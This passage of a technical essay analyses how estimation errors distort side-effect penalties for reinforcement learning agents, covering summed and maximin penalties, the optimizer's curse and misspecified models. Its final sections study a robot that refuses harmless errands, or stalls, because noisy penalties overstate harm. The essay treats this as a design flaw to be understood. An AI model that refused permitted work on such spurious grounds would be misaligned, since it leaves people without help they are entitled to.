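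Chance in the environment can lower this reward even if the agent has changed nothing. Suppose the agent and the imaginary agent are each equally likely to reach a goal in 1 step or 3 steps, independently of each other. Each takes 2 steps on average, but the slower of the two takes 3 steps in three cases out of four, so it averages 2.5 steps.

The next table applies the error model to these penalties. In each row, σ is the standard deviation of the error in one difference, and the true differences are all zero.

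| Penalty | How it combines differences | Average spurious penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues, expected return | signed mean | 0 |
| Alamdari and colleagues, clipped version | clipped mean | 0.40σ |
| Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability | clipped mean | 0.40σ |
| Tong and colleagues, random reward functions | clipped mean | 0.40σ |
| Turner and colleagues, neural-network version | mean of absolute differences | 0.80σ |
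| Turner and colleagues, original version with m reward functions | sum of absolute differences | 0.80σ × m before scaling |

The original version of attainable utility preservation used 30 auxiliary functions by default, which gives about 24σ. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, typically the sum of the values that doing nothing would leave attainable. That sum also grows with the number of functions, so in practice the penalty behaves like a mean.

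These figures are only a guide, because real errors in learned values may not be normally distributed or average zero. Reachability, for example, is always between 0 and 1.

### Errors that bystanders share

Averaging cannot remove an error that affects everyone equally. If the errors of any two bystanders have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has standard deviation

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the model with a common error c, ρ is the share of each error's variance that comes from c. As n grows, the second term under the root shrinks toward zero, leaving the first.

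| Bystanders (n) | Error of the mean, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.44σ | 0.74σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.33σ | 0.71σ |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.32σ | 0.71σ |

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of 100 estimates is about as precise as the mean of two independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 100 estimates to the equivalent of about nine. At a correlation of 0.5, the error in the sum is 71σ, compared with 10σ for independent errors. If the shared error is biased in one direction, as it is when the robot knows nothing about allergies, averaging over more students doesn't remove the bias.

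The learning procedure of Krakovna and colleagues shows how such an error can arise. The agent starts by assuming that it cannot get from any state to any other, and corrects this as it explores. When it first enters a state, it has no record of a way out, so almost every other state appears unreachable. Every term in the average is then wrong in the same direction, and the penalty is about as high as if the agent really could not reach the other states. In their experiments the agent explored for 9,000 episodes, long enough in a small grid world for most of this error to disappear.

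Random auxiliary functions may also be less independent than they look. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough to prevent the side effect in one environment. They took this as evidence that the values of different reward functions are correlated, since otherwise they would have expected to need an enormous number. Correlated values need not have correlated errors, but if the agent computes all the values from one model of its environment, a fault in that model can affect all of them.

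Using more auxiliary functions did not always help, either. In the 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight in a large simulated world. One function worked well, more than two worked poorly, and they could not explain why.

When errors are correlated, clipping still adds 0.40σ per unharmed bystander on average, but the clipped sum varies much more. When the common error is strongly negative, nearly every estimate is clipped to zero, and when it is strongly positive, nearly every estimate counts in full. The maximin penalty does not protect against a common error either.

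### A few very large errors

Cancellation also requires that no single error be much larger than the rest. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of confusing grams with kilograms for any one student, and that this mistake makes the estimate wrong by 1,000σ. Among 100 students, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63 per cent. If it happens once, the other 99 errors typically add up to only about 10σ and cannot offset it, so the sum is wrong by about 1,000σ and the mean by about 10σ.

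Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. The standard extreme example is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The average of n independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as one of them, so averaging a million estimates is no more accurate than using one.

Averaging still helps, but less, when the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^a, with a between 1 and 2. The errors then have infinite variance, and the typical error of the mean of n estimates shrinks as n^(1/a − 1) instead of 1/√n. With a = 1.5, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error to about a fifth, compared with a tenth for normal errors.

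For heavy-tailed errors of this kind, an exceptionally large total is usually due to one exceptionally large term. In symbols, for very large x,

P(sum of errors > x) ≈ n·P(one error > x) ≈ P(largest error > x)

The summed and the maximin penalty then tend to fail together, because of the same bad estimate.

Statisticians can reduce the influence of extreme values by using ranks. *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* (2026) describes a rank-based sum-type test that has performed well with heavy-tailed errors. A penalty cannot simply replace the losses with their ranks, because it would no longer reflect how much each person loses.

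### A limit for the worst case

Sometimes a designer knows how large an error can be but not how the errors are distributed. Let M be the size of the largest error, so every εᵢ lies between −M and M, and let bystander k have the largest true loss, L*.

1. The error of the mean is the average of the εᵢ. An average of numbers between −M and M also lies between −M and M.
2. Every estimate is at most its true loss plus M, and so at most L* + M. The largest estimate is therefore at most L* + M.
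3. The largest estimate is at least Xₖ, which is at least L* − M.

The mean and the maximum can therefore each be wrong by at most M, while the sum can be wrong by as much as nM. If every error equals M, the mean and the maximum are both wrong by exactly M, so averaging has no guaranteed advantage over taking the maximum against worst-case errors. Clipping does not change these limits, because a clipped estimate is never further from the clipped true loss than the original estimate was from the true loss.

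Turner and colleagues use a worst-case argument of this kind to prove that their penalty converges as the agent learns. To guarantee that the penalty for m auxiliary functions is within e of its final value, they require each learned value to be within e/(2m) of its own final value. The factor of 2 appears because each difference contains two values. The proof does not rely on errors cancelling, so with 30 functions and a tolerance of 1 point, each value must be accurate to within a sixtieth of a point.

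The mean regains an advantage if only a few estimates can be wrong. If j of n estimates are wrong by up to M each, the mean is off by at most jM/n, while a single wrong estimate can put the maximum off by the full M. For example, if 5 of 100 estimates are wrong by up to 10 points and the rest are exact, the mean is off by at most half a point, but the maximum may be off by 10.

The difference between random and worst-case errors also matters in fair division, the study of how to share out goods. In *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume the person dividing the goods has only noisy estimates of what each item is worth to each recipient. If both the true values and the errors are random, giving each item to the recipient with the highest estimate very probably leaves nobody envious of another's share. When the true values are fixed and the errors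 are known only to be bounded, they prove a limit on envy that no deterministic method can improve on. For random errors with fixed true values, they bound the largest error and then apply the worst-case result.

### How large a harm has to be

If errors are random and independent, the sum and the maximum detect different kinds of harm. An agent gives up an action when β times the penalty exceeds the task reward, so the weight β in effect sets a threshold for the penalty. A false alarm occurs when a harmless action's penalty exceeds that threshold. Suppose there are 100 bystanders, and the designer sets one threshold for the sum and another for the maximum so that each gives false alarms 1 per cent of the time. How large must a real loss be for each penalty to exceed its threshold 90 per cent of the time?

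Without clipping, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10σ. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1 per cent of the time, so the threshold is 23.3σ. For the sum to exceed the threshold 90 per cent of the time, the true total must be another 1.28 standard deviations higher, or about 36σ. That total could be one person losing 36σ or all 100 people losing 0.36σ each.

For the maximum, the threshold is 3.72σ, which each unharmed bystander's estimated loss has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding. For a 90 per cent chance of exceeding it, one person's loss must therefore reach 3.72σ + 1.28σ, or 5σ. If all 100 people suffer an equal loss, 1.7σ each gives the same chance, because only one of the estimates has to exceed the threshold.

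| People harmed, out of 100 | Loss each, for the maximum | Loss each, for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0σ | 36σ |
| 5 | 3.4σ | 7.2σ |
| 10 | 2.9σ | 3.6σ |
| 20 | 2.5σ | 1.8σ |
| 100 | 1.7σ | 0.36σ |

The maximum is more sensitive than the sum when up to 13 people are harmed, and less sensitive when 14 or more are. The gap for a single victim widens as the group grows. Among 10 bystanders, a loss to one person must reach 4.4σ to be detected by the maximum and 11σ by the sum. Among 1,000, the figures are 5.5σ and 114σ.

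If σ is 2 points, the allergic student's loss of 6 points in the kitchen example is 3σ. With three students and the same false-alarm rate, the maximum exceeds its threshold 62 per cent of the time and the sum 28 per cent. With 100 students, the maximum exceeds its threshold 24 per cent of the time and the sum only 2 per cent, hardly more often than when nobody is harmed.

The opposite happens when everyone loses a little. If each of the 100 students loses 1 point, or 0.5σ, the sum exceeds its threshold more than 99 per cent of the time and the maximum only 6 per cent. The maximin penalty would usually miss this total loss of 100 points.

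Clipping makes the sum better at revealing harm to one person if the designer knows σ and raises the threshold to account for the spurious 40σ. Under the same model, the loss to one person must then reach roughly 22σ instead of 36σ, because clipping removes part of the noise from the other 99 estimates. An equal loss to everyone must reach about 0.40σ each, slightly more than without clipping. If the designer ignores the 40σ and keeps the threshold at 23.3σ, nearly every harmless action causes a false alarm.

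The sum loses most of its advantage when the errors are largely shared, because a shared error looks exactly like an equal harm to everyone. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, an equal loss to everyone must reach 2.6σ per person for the sum and about 2.8σ per person for the maximum. A loss to one person must reach about 256σ for the sum, but still just under 5σ for the maximum.

### Sum-type and max-type tests

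Statisticians face this trade-off when they test whether many quantities are all zero. They call the alternative hypothesis dense if many of the quantities differ modestly from zero, and sparse if only a few differ from it at all. According to the book *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), sum-type statistics suit dense alternatives and max-type statistics suit sparse ones. *Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations that include heavy-tailed errors.

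The sums in this literature are often sums of squares, in which gains cannot offset losses. *A general method for combining different family-based rare-variant tests of association* calls the genetic tests linear if they add up effects and quadratic if they use squares. *Progress in methods for rare variant association* explains that linear tests are strongest when most variants act in the same direction, and quadratic tests when many variants have no effect or their effects point in opposite directions. As a penalty, a sum of squares would count gains as harms, much as absolute differences do.

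*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the sum of squares with the maximum. If only one of p quantities differs from zero, the sum of squares can detect it when the difference is of the order of p^(1/4) standard deviations, while the maximum needs only about √(2 ln p). For a million quantities, p^(1/4) is about 32 and √(2 ln p) is about 5.3. One of the paper's examples is the search for genes that influence a trait. Researchers screen between 300,000 and a million genetic markers, usually expect only a few to matter, and usually apply what is in effect a maximum test.

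With 100 bystanders and the error rates used above, the smallest loss the sum of squares can reliably detect is 7.9σ if one person bears it and 0.79σ each if everyone does. Both thresholds fall between those of the maximum and the ordinary sum. If 10 people are harmed, the threshold is 2.5σ each, which is lower than that of either the maximum or the ordinary sum.

Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that the sum-of-squares test has the highest guaranteed chance of detecting any pattern whose squared effects add up to a given amount. For large p, the maximum test has the highest guaranteed chance of detecting any pattern whose largest effect has a given size. The designer therefore has to decide which harms the agent most needs to avoid before using these results to choose a penalty.

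Arias-Castro and colleagues also show when each test is close to optimal if the number of quantities, p, is very large. For the sum of squares, at least about √p of the quantities must differ from zero, and for the maximum, no more than about p^(1/4). Among 10,000 bystanders, that means about 100 or more harmed people for the sum of squares and about 10 or fewer for the maximum. Between these numbers, both tests are suboptimal and sometimes fail completely.

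A method called higher criticism covers this middle range. According to *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, John Tukey introduced it in his 1976 class notes at Princeton. The method counts how many estimates exceed a cut-off, compares the count with what noise alone would produce, and repeats this for every cut-off. For example, among 100 unharmed bystanders, about 2.3 estimates should exceed 2σ. If 8 do, the count is nearly 4 standard deviations too high, even if none of the 8 is large enough to stand out alone. The method needs no prior guess about how many people are harmed or how badly. But it only shows that someone is probably harmed, and a penalty also needs to reflect the size of the loss.

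No method can detect arbitrarily small harms. When 10 people among 10,000 are harmed, the formula from Arias-Castro and colleagues gives a limit of about 2.1σ per person. Below that limit, every test becomes no better than random guessing as the group grows.

*Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) points out that researchers often don't know whether the alternative is dense or sparse, so they combine both types of test. The simplest way is to run both and allow each half of the permitted false alarms. For the 100 bystanders, this raises the loss needed for detection from 5.0σ to 5.2σ when one person bears it all, and from 0.36σ to 0.39σ per person when everyone shares it.

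## The optimizer's curse when an agent picks the least harmful-looking action

The calculations so far cover one action at a time, but an agent chooses among several, which adds another error. An action can have the lowest estimated penalty because it does little harm or because its estimation errors are negative. An agent that picks the lowest estimate therefore tends to pick an action whose harm is underestimated.

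Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler described it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), traces the term to their paper.

### Three worthless options

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The estimates are correct on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes that option can expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. With four options the expected disappointment is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The largest of several bystanders' errors has the same averages because it is also the maximum of several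 normal draws. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about 2 for 30 options from a textbook by Russell and Norvig.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints these examples and proves that the expected disappointment is never negative. The proof adds one step to the earlier one for bystanders. The highest estimate is on average at least the true value of the best option, and the chosen option's true value cannot exceed the best option's. The signs are reversed for penalties, so if every action's estimated penalty is correct on average, the lowest estimate is on average too low for the action it belongs to.

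The curse is strongest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The figures in their paper came from a faulty simulation, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. Ben-Haim's notes still show the old figures, which give a disappointment of 0.22 at Δ = 1 instead of the corrected 0.54.

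| Gap between options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Despite the curse, choosing the option with the highest estimate is still best when all the estimates are equally reliable and the decision maker knows nothing else about the options. The result will just be worse than expected. This can matter for an agent with a side-effect penalty, because the agent weighs the penalty against its task reward. If it underestimates the penalty, it may take an action it should have avoided.

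### Ten harmless actions and 100 bystanders

Suppose the kitchen robot can choose among ten actions, none of which affects any of 100 residents, so every action's true penalty is zero. The robot estimates each action's loss to each resident, and these 1,000 estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. It takes the action with the lowest estimated penalty.

| Penalty | Average estimate for one action | Average estimate for the chosen action |
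|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | −15σ |
| Mean | 0 | −0.15σ |
| Clipped sum | 40σ | 31σ |
| Largest loss (maximin) | 2.5σ | 1.9σ |

When the robot minimizes summed harm, this is Smith and Winkler's case with ten options. Each total has an error of standard deviation 10σ, and the lowest of the ten averages 1.54 × 10σ below zero, so the robot understates the total harm by about 15σ, or 0.15σ per person. If σ is 2 points, it estimates that an action that affects nobody makes the residents better off by 31 points in total, on average.

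The maximin penalty involves two selections that bias the estimate in opposite directions. Each action's penalty is based on the highest estimated harm to any resident, which favours positive errors. The robot then picks the action with the lowest penalty, which favours negative errors. The first effect is stronger here. The largest of 100 errors averages 2.5σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.43σ across actions, so the lowest of ten such maxima is only about 0.6σ below the average. The robot still estimates that the chosen action harms someone by 1.9σ, or nearly 4 points.

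The clipped sum behaves like the maximum in this respect. Clipping adds about 40σ of spurious harm to every action, and choosing the least harmful-looking of ten actions removes only about 9σ of it.

### How many actions it takes to cancel the overstatement

With enough actions to choose from, the robot will find one for which every error is negative, and the maximin penalty will then understate the harm. For n bystanders and K harmless actions, we can derive in three steps how large K must be for this to become more likely than not.

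1. An action's largest estimated loss is below zero only if all n errors are negative. Each is negative with probability 1/2, so this has probability 1/2ⁿ.
2. The chosen action's largest estimated loss is above zero only if this happens for none of the K actions, which has probability (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^K.
3. This probability equals 1/2 when K = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − 1/2ⁿ)), which is approximately 0.69 × 2ⁿ.

At that number of actions, the chosen action's estimated worst loss has a median of zero. With fewer actions the robot usually overstates the worst loss, and with more it usually understates it. The crossover is at 710 actions for 10 bystanders, about 727,000 for 20, and about 9 × 10²⁹ for 100. The approximation is less accurate for very small groups. For three bystanders it gives 5.5 actions, while the exact figure is 5.2.

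The derivation uses only the sign of each error, so the errors need not be normal or equally large, as long as they are independent and each is as likely to be negative as positive. The next table does assume normal errors and gives medians instead of averages.

| Harmless actions | Sum, 100 bystanders | Largest loss, 100 bystanders | Largest loss, 10 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5σ | 1.5σ |
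| 10 | −15σ | 1.9σ | 0.7σ |
| 100 | −25σ | 1.7σ | 0.3σ |
| 1,000 | −32σ | 1.5σ | −0.04σ |
| 1,000,000 | −48σ | 1.1σ | −0.7σ |

The summed penalty's median error is zero for a single action and negative as soon as there are two. The maximin penalty's median error falls slowly as actions are added, and even past the crossover the understatement is small. With a million actions and 10 bystanders, the median is only 0.7σ too low.

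### Errors that actions or bystanders share

A realistic agent chooses among policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation, and there can be a huge number of them. In a grid world with four possible moves per step, there are 4⁵⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, sequences of 50 moves, which is more than the crossover for 100 bystanders. But two routes through a kitchen that differ in one step have almost the same effects, and a robot's estimates for them will have almost the same errors. Millions of such routes may offer no more chances of a lucky error than a handful of very different actions.

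Smith and Winkler expected errors to be shared in this way. In their example, several plans for developing an oil field depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the ranking of the plans may not change. Positive correlation between the options' errors therefore weakens the curse.

The estimated losses for every action in a side-effect penalty use the same baseline values, so their errors are partly shared. Suppose the errors in the baseline value and in the value after the action are independent and equally large, so that the baseline contributes half of the variance. With ten actions and 100 bystanders, the sum then understates the chosen action's harm by an average of 11σ instead of 15σ. Under maximin, one bystander whose baseline value is badly overestimated will appear to lose from every action, so the agent has to consider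 more actions to find one that seems to harm nobody. For 10 bystanders, the crossover rises from 710 actions to nearly 10,000.

Errors that bystanders share within one action do the opposite. If the common error c and each bystander's own error uᵢ have the same variance, the correlation is 0.5. All n errors are negative exactly when −c is larger than every uᵢ. By symmetry, each of these n + 1 quantities is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1), not 1/2ⁿ. If each action has its own independent c, the maximin penalty is more likely than not to understate the harm once there are 8 actions for 10 bystanders, or 70 actions for 100 bystanders.

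This is probably the more dangerous case. For 100 bystanders, it reduces the crossover from a 30-digit number to 70. The robot might misjudge a cleaning product for everybody because it has the wrong information about what the product contains. Each new product is another chance of a mistake that hides the harm to all the residents at once. If c is instead the same for every action, as with one faulty allergen sensor, it shifts all the penalties equally and doesn't affect which action the robot picks.

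### Uncertain actions

When some estimates are noisier than others, the summed penalty favors actions with noisier estimates, while the maximin penalty favors actions the agent knows better. In an example with ten bystanders and ten harmless actions, the errors have standard deviation σ for five of the actions and 0.2σ for the other five, which the agent knows better. If noise didn't affect the choice, the agent would choose one of the noisier actions half the time.

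| Penalty | Chance that the chosen action is a noisy one |
|---|---|
| Sum | 92% |
| Clipped sum | 4% |
| Largest loss (maximin) | 2% |

The total for a noisy action has a standard deviation of 3.2σ, compared with 0.6σ for a well-known one. Noisy totals spread further in both directions, so the lowest of the ten totals is usually a noisy one, as is the highest. Under the maximin penalty, estimation error alone gives each noisy action a worst loss that averages 1.54σ, compared with 0.31σ for a well-known action. The agent picks a noisy action only if nearly all of its ten errors happen to be low.

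A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a small example of the attraction to noise. Someone must choose among ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two throws of a twenty-sided die. Five of these nine labels are above 50, and the highest is 60, so whoever picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins.

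The commenter chose the contents of the boxes in the coin example, but a simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, shows the same thing when the true values vary at random. It compares 30 charitable projects whose true effects all come from one distribution. The estimates are fairly good for 15 of them, and the errors are four times as large for the other 15. Over 10,000 runs, the project with the highest estimate was one of the uncertain ones 93 per cent of the time. The choice between the best-looking uncertain project and the best-looking well-understood one was wrong in about 70 per cent of runs. A donor who ignored the uncertain projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives. Choosing the highest estimated benefit is equivalent to choosing the lowest summed loss, so a robot with a signed sum has the same problem.

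Maximin steers the agent away from actions it knows little about because of spurious harm, regardless of how dangerous those actions are. In the calculation above, every action is harmless, and the robot still avoids the noisy ones. If one of them were better for the residents than any familiar action, the maximin penalty would often hide this too.

With enough actions to choose from, the maximin penalty also stops avoiding uncertain actions and starts to favour them. If there are still ten bystanders and half of the actions are noisy, the crossover is at about 1,400 actions, where the penalty picks a noisy action about half the time. With 10,000 actions it picks one 96 per cent of the time, because several actions of each kind then have negative errors for all ten bystanders, and the noisy ones among them have the lower harm estimates.

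### When the model itself is wrong

Splitting the data, as described earlier, keeps the random errors that influenced a choice out of the estimate of its effects. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that sample splitting can fail completely when the model is wrong. They use "winner's curse" for the inflated results an analyst gets by choosing a policy with a predictive model and then evaluating that policy with a model of the same kind.

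Their first construction has a single decision, a number t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a maximum at some point t₀, then drops in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. The past data cover all values of t evenly, contain no noise and are unlimited. The analyst fits a straight line through zero, which is the wrong shape. If the maximum is M, the slope of the best-fitting line is

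(1 + t₀)·M / 2

The line is highest at t = 1, so the analyst chooses t = 1 and expects an outcome of (1 + t₀)M/2, but the true outcome there is 0.

With t₀ = 0.99 and M = 10, the line predicts 9.95 at t = 1, but its root-mean-square error over all the data is 0.58. Almost all of the error is in the last hundredth of the range. Moving t₀ closer to 1 makes the average error arbitrarily small, while the prediction for the chosen action stays almost 10 points too high. Sample splitting doesn't correct this, because both halves of the data produce the same line.

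For a side-effect penalty, t could be the strength of a disinfectant, with each resident's value following the curve above. A stronger mixture makes the kitchen cleaner, until at almost full strength the fumes make it unusable. The baseline is a kitchen cleaned at half strength, which has a true value of 5.05 points for each resident. A robot with the straight-line model estimates that full strength would make every resident about 5 points better off, when it would actually make them about 5 points worse off.

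Full strength has the lowest estimated loss for every resident, so the robot chooses it whether the penalty uses the sum or the maximum. The errors cannot cancel because they all have the same sign, and the maximin penalty cannot reveal harm to the worst-off resident because every estimate shows a gain. This is an extreme case of the shared error in the earlier calculation, and the robot selects the misjudged action without needing many random draws.

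A more flexible model avoids this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can make another. Flexible models need regularization, which shrinks their coefficients so that they don't fit random noise. The second construction involves choosing whether to send refugees to town A or town B. A refugee's outcome depends on one personal characteristic, x, and equals b·x in either town. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data cannot separate an effect that x has everywhere from an effect that it has only in B. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, gives half of b to each.

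The two halves add up to the right answer for B, so the model is accurate for almost everyone in the data. Only one half applies for A, so the model predicts b·x/2, and people with a negative x seem to do only half as badly there as they really would. A policy that sends them to A therefore appears to raise the average outcome by about 0.20b, although the choice of town makes no difference to anyone. The model is able to represent the truth, but fitting it to separate samples gives nearly the same wrong answer each time.

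A robot's estimates for rare actions could go wrong in the same way. If it has seldom used a chemical, regularization may pull that chemical's estimated harm towards zero, making it look safer than a familiar one whose modest harm the robot has measured well. Maximin's avoidance of uncertain actions therefore depends on the assumption that a lack of data makes the estimates scatter. When a lack of data shrinks them instead, the maximin penalty can favour unfamiliar actions from the start.

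### Evidence from refugee placement

To see how often researchers risk this problem, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to improve a decision and report the size of the improvement. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 evaluated the improvement with a model from the same family as the one used to choose the decision, and 35 used the same fitted model for both. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Accuracy isn't enough, as the disinfectant example shows, because accuracy on past data is an average over past actions, and the optimizer may pick one that was rarely taken.

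To measure the effect in a realistic setting, they simulated the placement of refugees in American cities. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was half a personal effect and half a city effect. Because the two effects did not interact and every city was filled to capacity, no assignment could change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others among 43 locations, and repeated this 250 times. Model-based estimates showed gains of around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Earlier studies of real refugees that used such methods had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

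The illusion was extreme for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and moderate for the other two types of model. The researchers also retrained the models on random resamples of the training data and evaluated the assignments again. This removed none of the bias for LASSO, a regularized regression, some of it for the boosted trees, and most of it for honest random forests. Bastani and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, because other versions of the simulation gave different results.

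They expect the worst problems with a medium amount of data. With little data, the model is obviously unreliable, and with a lot, analysts can check the chosen policy directly. In between, a model can look accurate and stable on average even though there are too few cases to test the rare situations that the optimizer selects.

The simulation shows that the method can report large gains where none exist, but not that the gains reported for real refugees were false, as the paper presenting it acknowledges. Some of the researchers behind the original proposal have since checked those gains in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used inverse probability weighting, which needs no predictive model to judge the result. It uses only data on refugees who happened to go to the place the algorithm would have chosen, and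 gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely.

On the original data, where 33.7 per cent of refugees found work, the model-based method had estimated a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points, and a version that also uses the model's predictions and corrects them with observed outcomes gave 9.6. Bansak and colleagues report no evidence of a winner's curse. They suggest that regularization may have led their models to understate the differences between places, which would make the estimated gains too small. In the example that Bastani and colleagues construct, regularization inflates the gains instead, so its effect depends on the data.

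The check is reassuring but imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points for the 14.2-point gain, and from −4.5 to 23.6 points for the 9.6-point gain. In several other versions of the analysis, the interval is entirely above zero, which suggests that at least some of the gain is real. An overstatement of a few points would still be hard to detect in data like these.

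A designer could test a side-effect penalty in a similar way, by comparing the estimated losses for the robot's preferred actions with what happened to bystanders when it took those actions. This works only for actions the robot has taken reasonably often, and there would be almost no cases to compare for the disinfectant at full strength.

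## How the errors change what the agent does

An overstated penalty matters only if it changes the agent's choice. Suppose a robot runs errands in a building with 100 residents. As before, the errors are independent, with standard deviation σ. Carrying a parcel upstairs earns the robot a task reward of 2σ and harms nobody, so it should make the delivery. The penalty weight β is 1 and doing nothing scores zero, so the robot refuses the errand whenever the estimated penalty is above 2σ.

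### How often the robot refuses

| Penalty | Chance of refusing if nobody is harmed | Chance of refusing if one resident loses 3σ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss (maximin) | 90% | 98% |
| Sum | 42% | 54% |
| Mean | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Clipped sum | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Under the maximin penalty, the robot goes only if all 100 estimates are at most 2σ, the errand's reward. Each one is with probability 0.97725, and 0.97725¹⁰⁰ is about 0.10, so the robot refuses about 90 per cent of the time. The error in the sum has a standard deviation of 10σ, so the reward is 0.2 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds that 42 per cent of the time, and the robot refuses equally often. The error in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, so the robot would refuse only if the error exceeded 20 standard deviations, which practically never happens. The clipped sum averages 40σ because of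 the clipping bias calculated earlier. It practically never falls as low as 2σ, so the robot almost always refuses.

In the last column the loss is larger than the reward, so a robot that adds up losses or looks at the largest one should refuse. With the signed sum, the robot refuses about half the time in both columns. With the mean, it never refuses, because a weight of 1 is far too small for a penalty based on the mean. Even a loss of 100σ to one resident raises the mean by only 1σ.

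With a different weight, the robot refuses when the penalty exceeds 2σ/β. The next table shows the chance that the robot refuses the harmless errand, rounded to the nearest per cent where possible.

| Weight β | Largest loss | Sum | Mean | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 34% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
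| 100 | 100% | 50% | 42% | 100% |

Under the signed sum, the robot refuses at most half the time, however large the weight, because the sum's errors are negative as often as positive. Under the maximin penalty, the largest of 100 errors varies little from one errand to the next, so the chance of refusing rises sharply, from 5 per cent at a weight of 0.61 to 95 per cent at 1.06.

### Why doing nothing has an advantage

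If estimation error raises every errand's penalty by the same amount B, the ranking of the errands doesn't change, but doing nothing still scores zero. The robot will choose a harmless errand over doing nothing only if the errand is worth more than βB. For harmless errands at a weight of 1, B averages 2.5σ under the maximin penalty and 40σ under the clipped sum.

The stepwise inaction baseline gives doing nothing a score of zero, which is sensible when the values are exact. When they are noisy, doing nothing is the only option the robot can score without error. If it had to estimate the penalty for inaction with independent errors of the same size, both options would have about 2.5σ of spurious harm, and the robot would refuse the errand less than 1 per cent of the time.

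In practice the overstatement also differs between actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that overestimating all learned action values equally might do no damage, but overestimating them unevenly leads the agent to worse policies. The maximin penalty overstates the harm of harmless actions most. For example, a harmless errand worth 3σ has a true score of 3σ, while an errand worth 4σ that harms a single resident by 3σ has a true score of 1σ. With the average biases found earlier (2.51σ and 0.23σ), their estimated scores are about 0.5σ and 0.8σ, so on average the harmful errand looks better.

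Longer errands accumulate more spurious harm. The stepwise baseline counts a real change only once, but the robot makes a new comparison at every step, and each comparison adds spurious harm. Under the maximin penalty, a ten-step errand accumulates about 25σ of it. Having more errands to choose from makes it more likely that at least one looks acceptable. If the robot can pick from ten harmless errands worth 2σ each, with independent errors, all ten look too harmful only 35 per cent of the time.

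More accurate estimates reduce this bias towards inaction, but they can strengthen another one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider environments where any small movement leads to a very different future, as with the weather. A penalty on change is then large for everything the agent does, and an agent that predicts consequences in more detail sees more changes to count. They conclude that the penalty has to separate harmful changes from neutral ones.

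Alamdari and colleagues point out a further incentive to stall. Their agent receives the reward for other people's future only when it finishes, so if that future has negative value, it can avoid the negative reward by never finishing. They prove that this cannot happen when there is no discounting, every step reduces the agent's reward and the agent is always able to finish. Where those conditions fail, noise could strengthen the incentive under their two minimum rules, because it tends to make those rules understate the value of other people's future.

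### Fresh and persistent errors

If a robot has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to deliver the parcels, how its refusals are spread over time and across buildings depends on whether its errors persist. If it estimates all the losses afresh each morning, with new independent errors, it delivers on about 3 days out of 30. If its errors persist because they come from a fixed model of the residents, the robots in 90 per cent of buildings never deliver and the robots in the other 10 per cent deliver every day.

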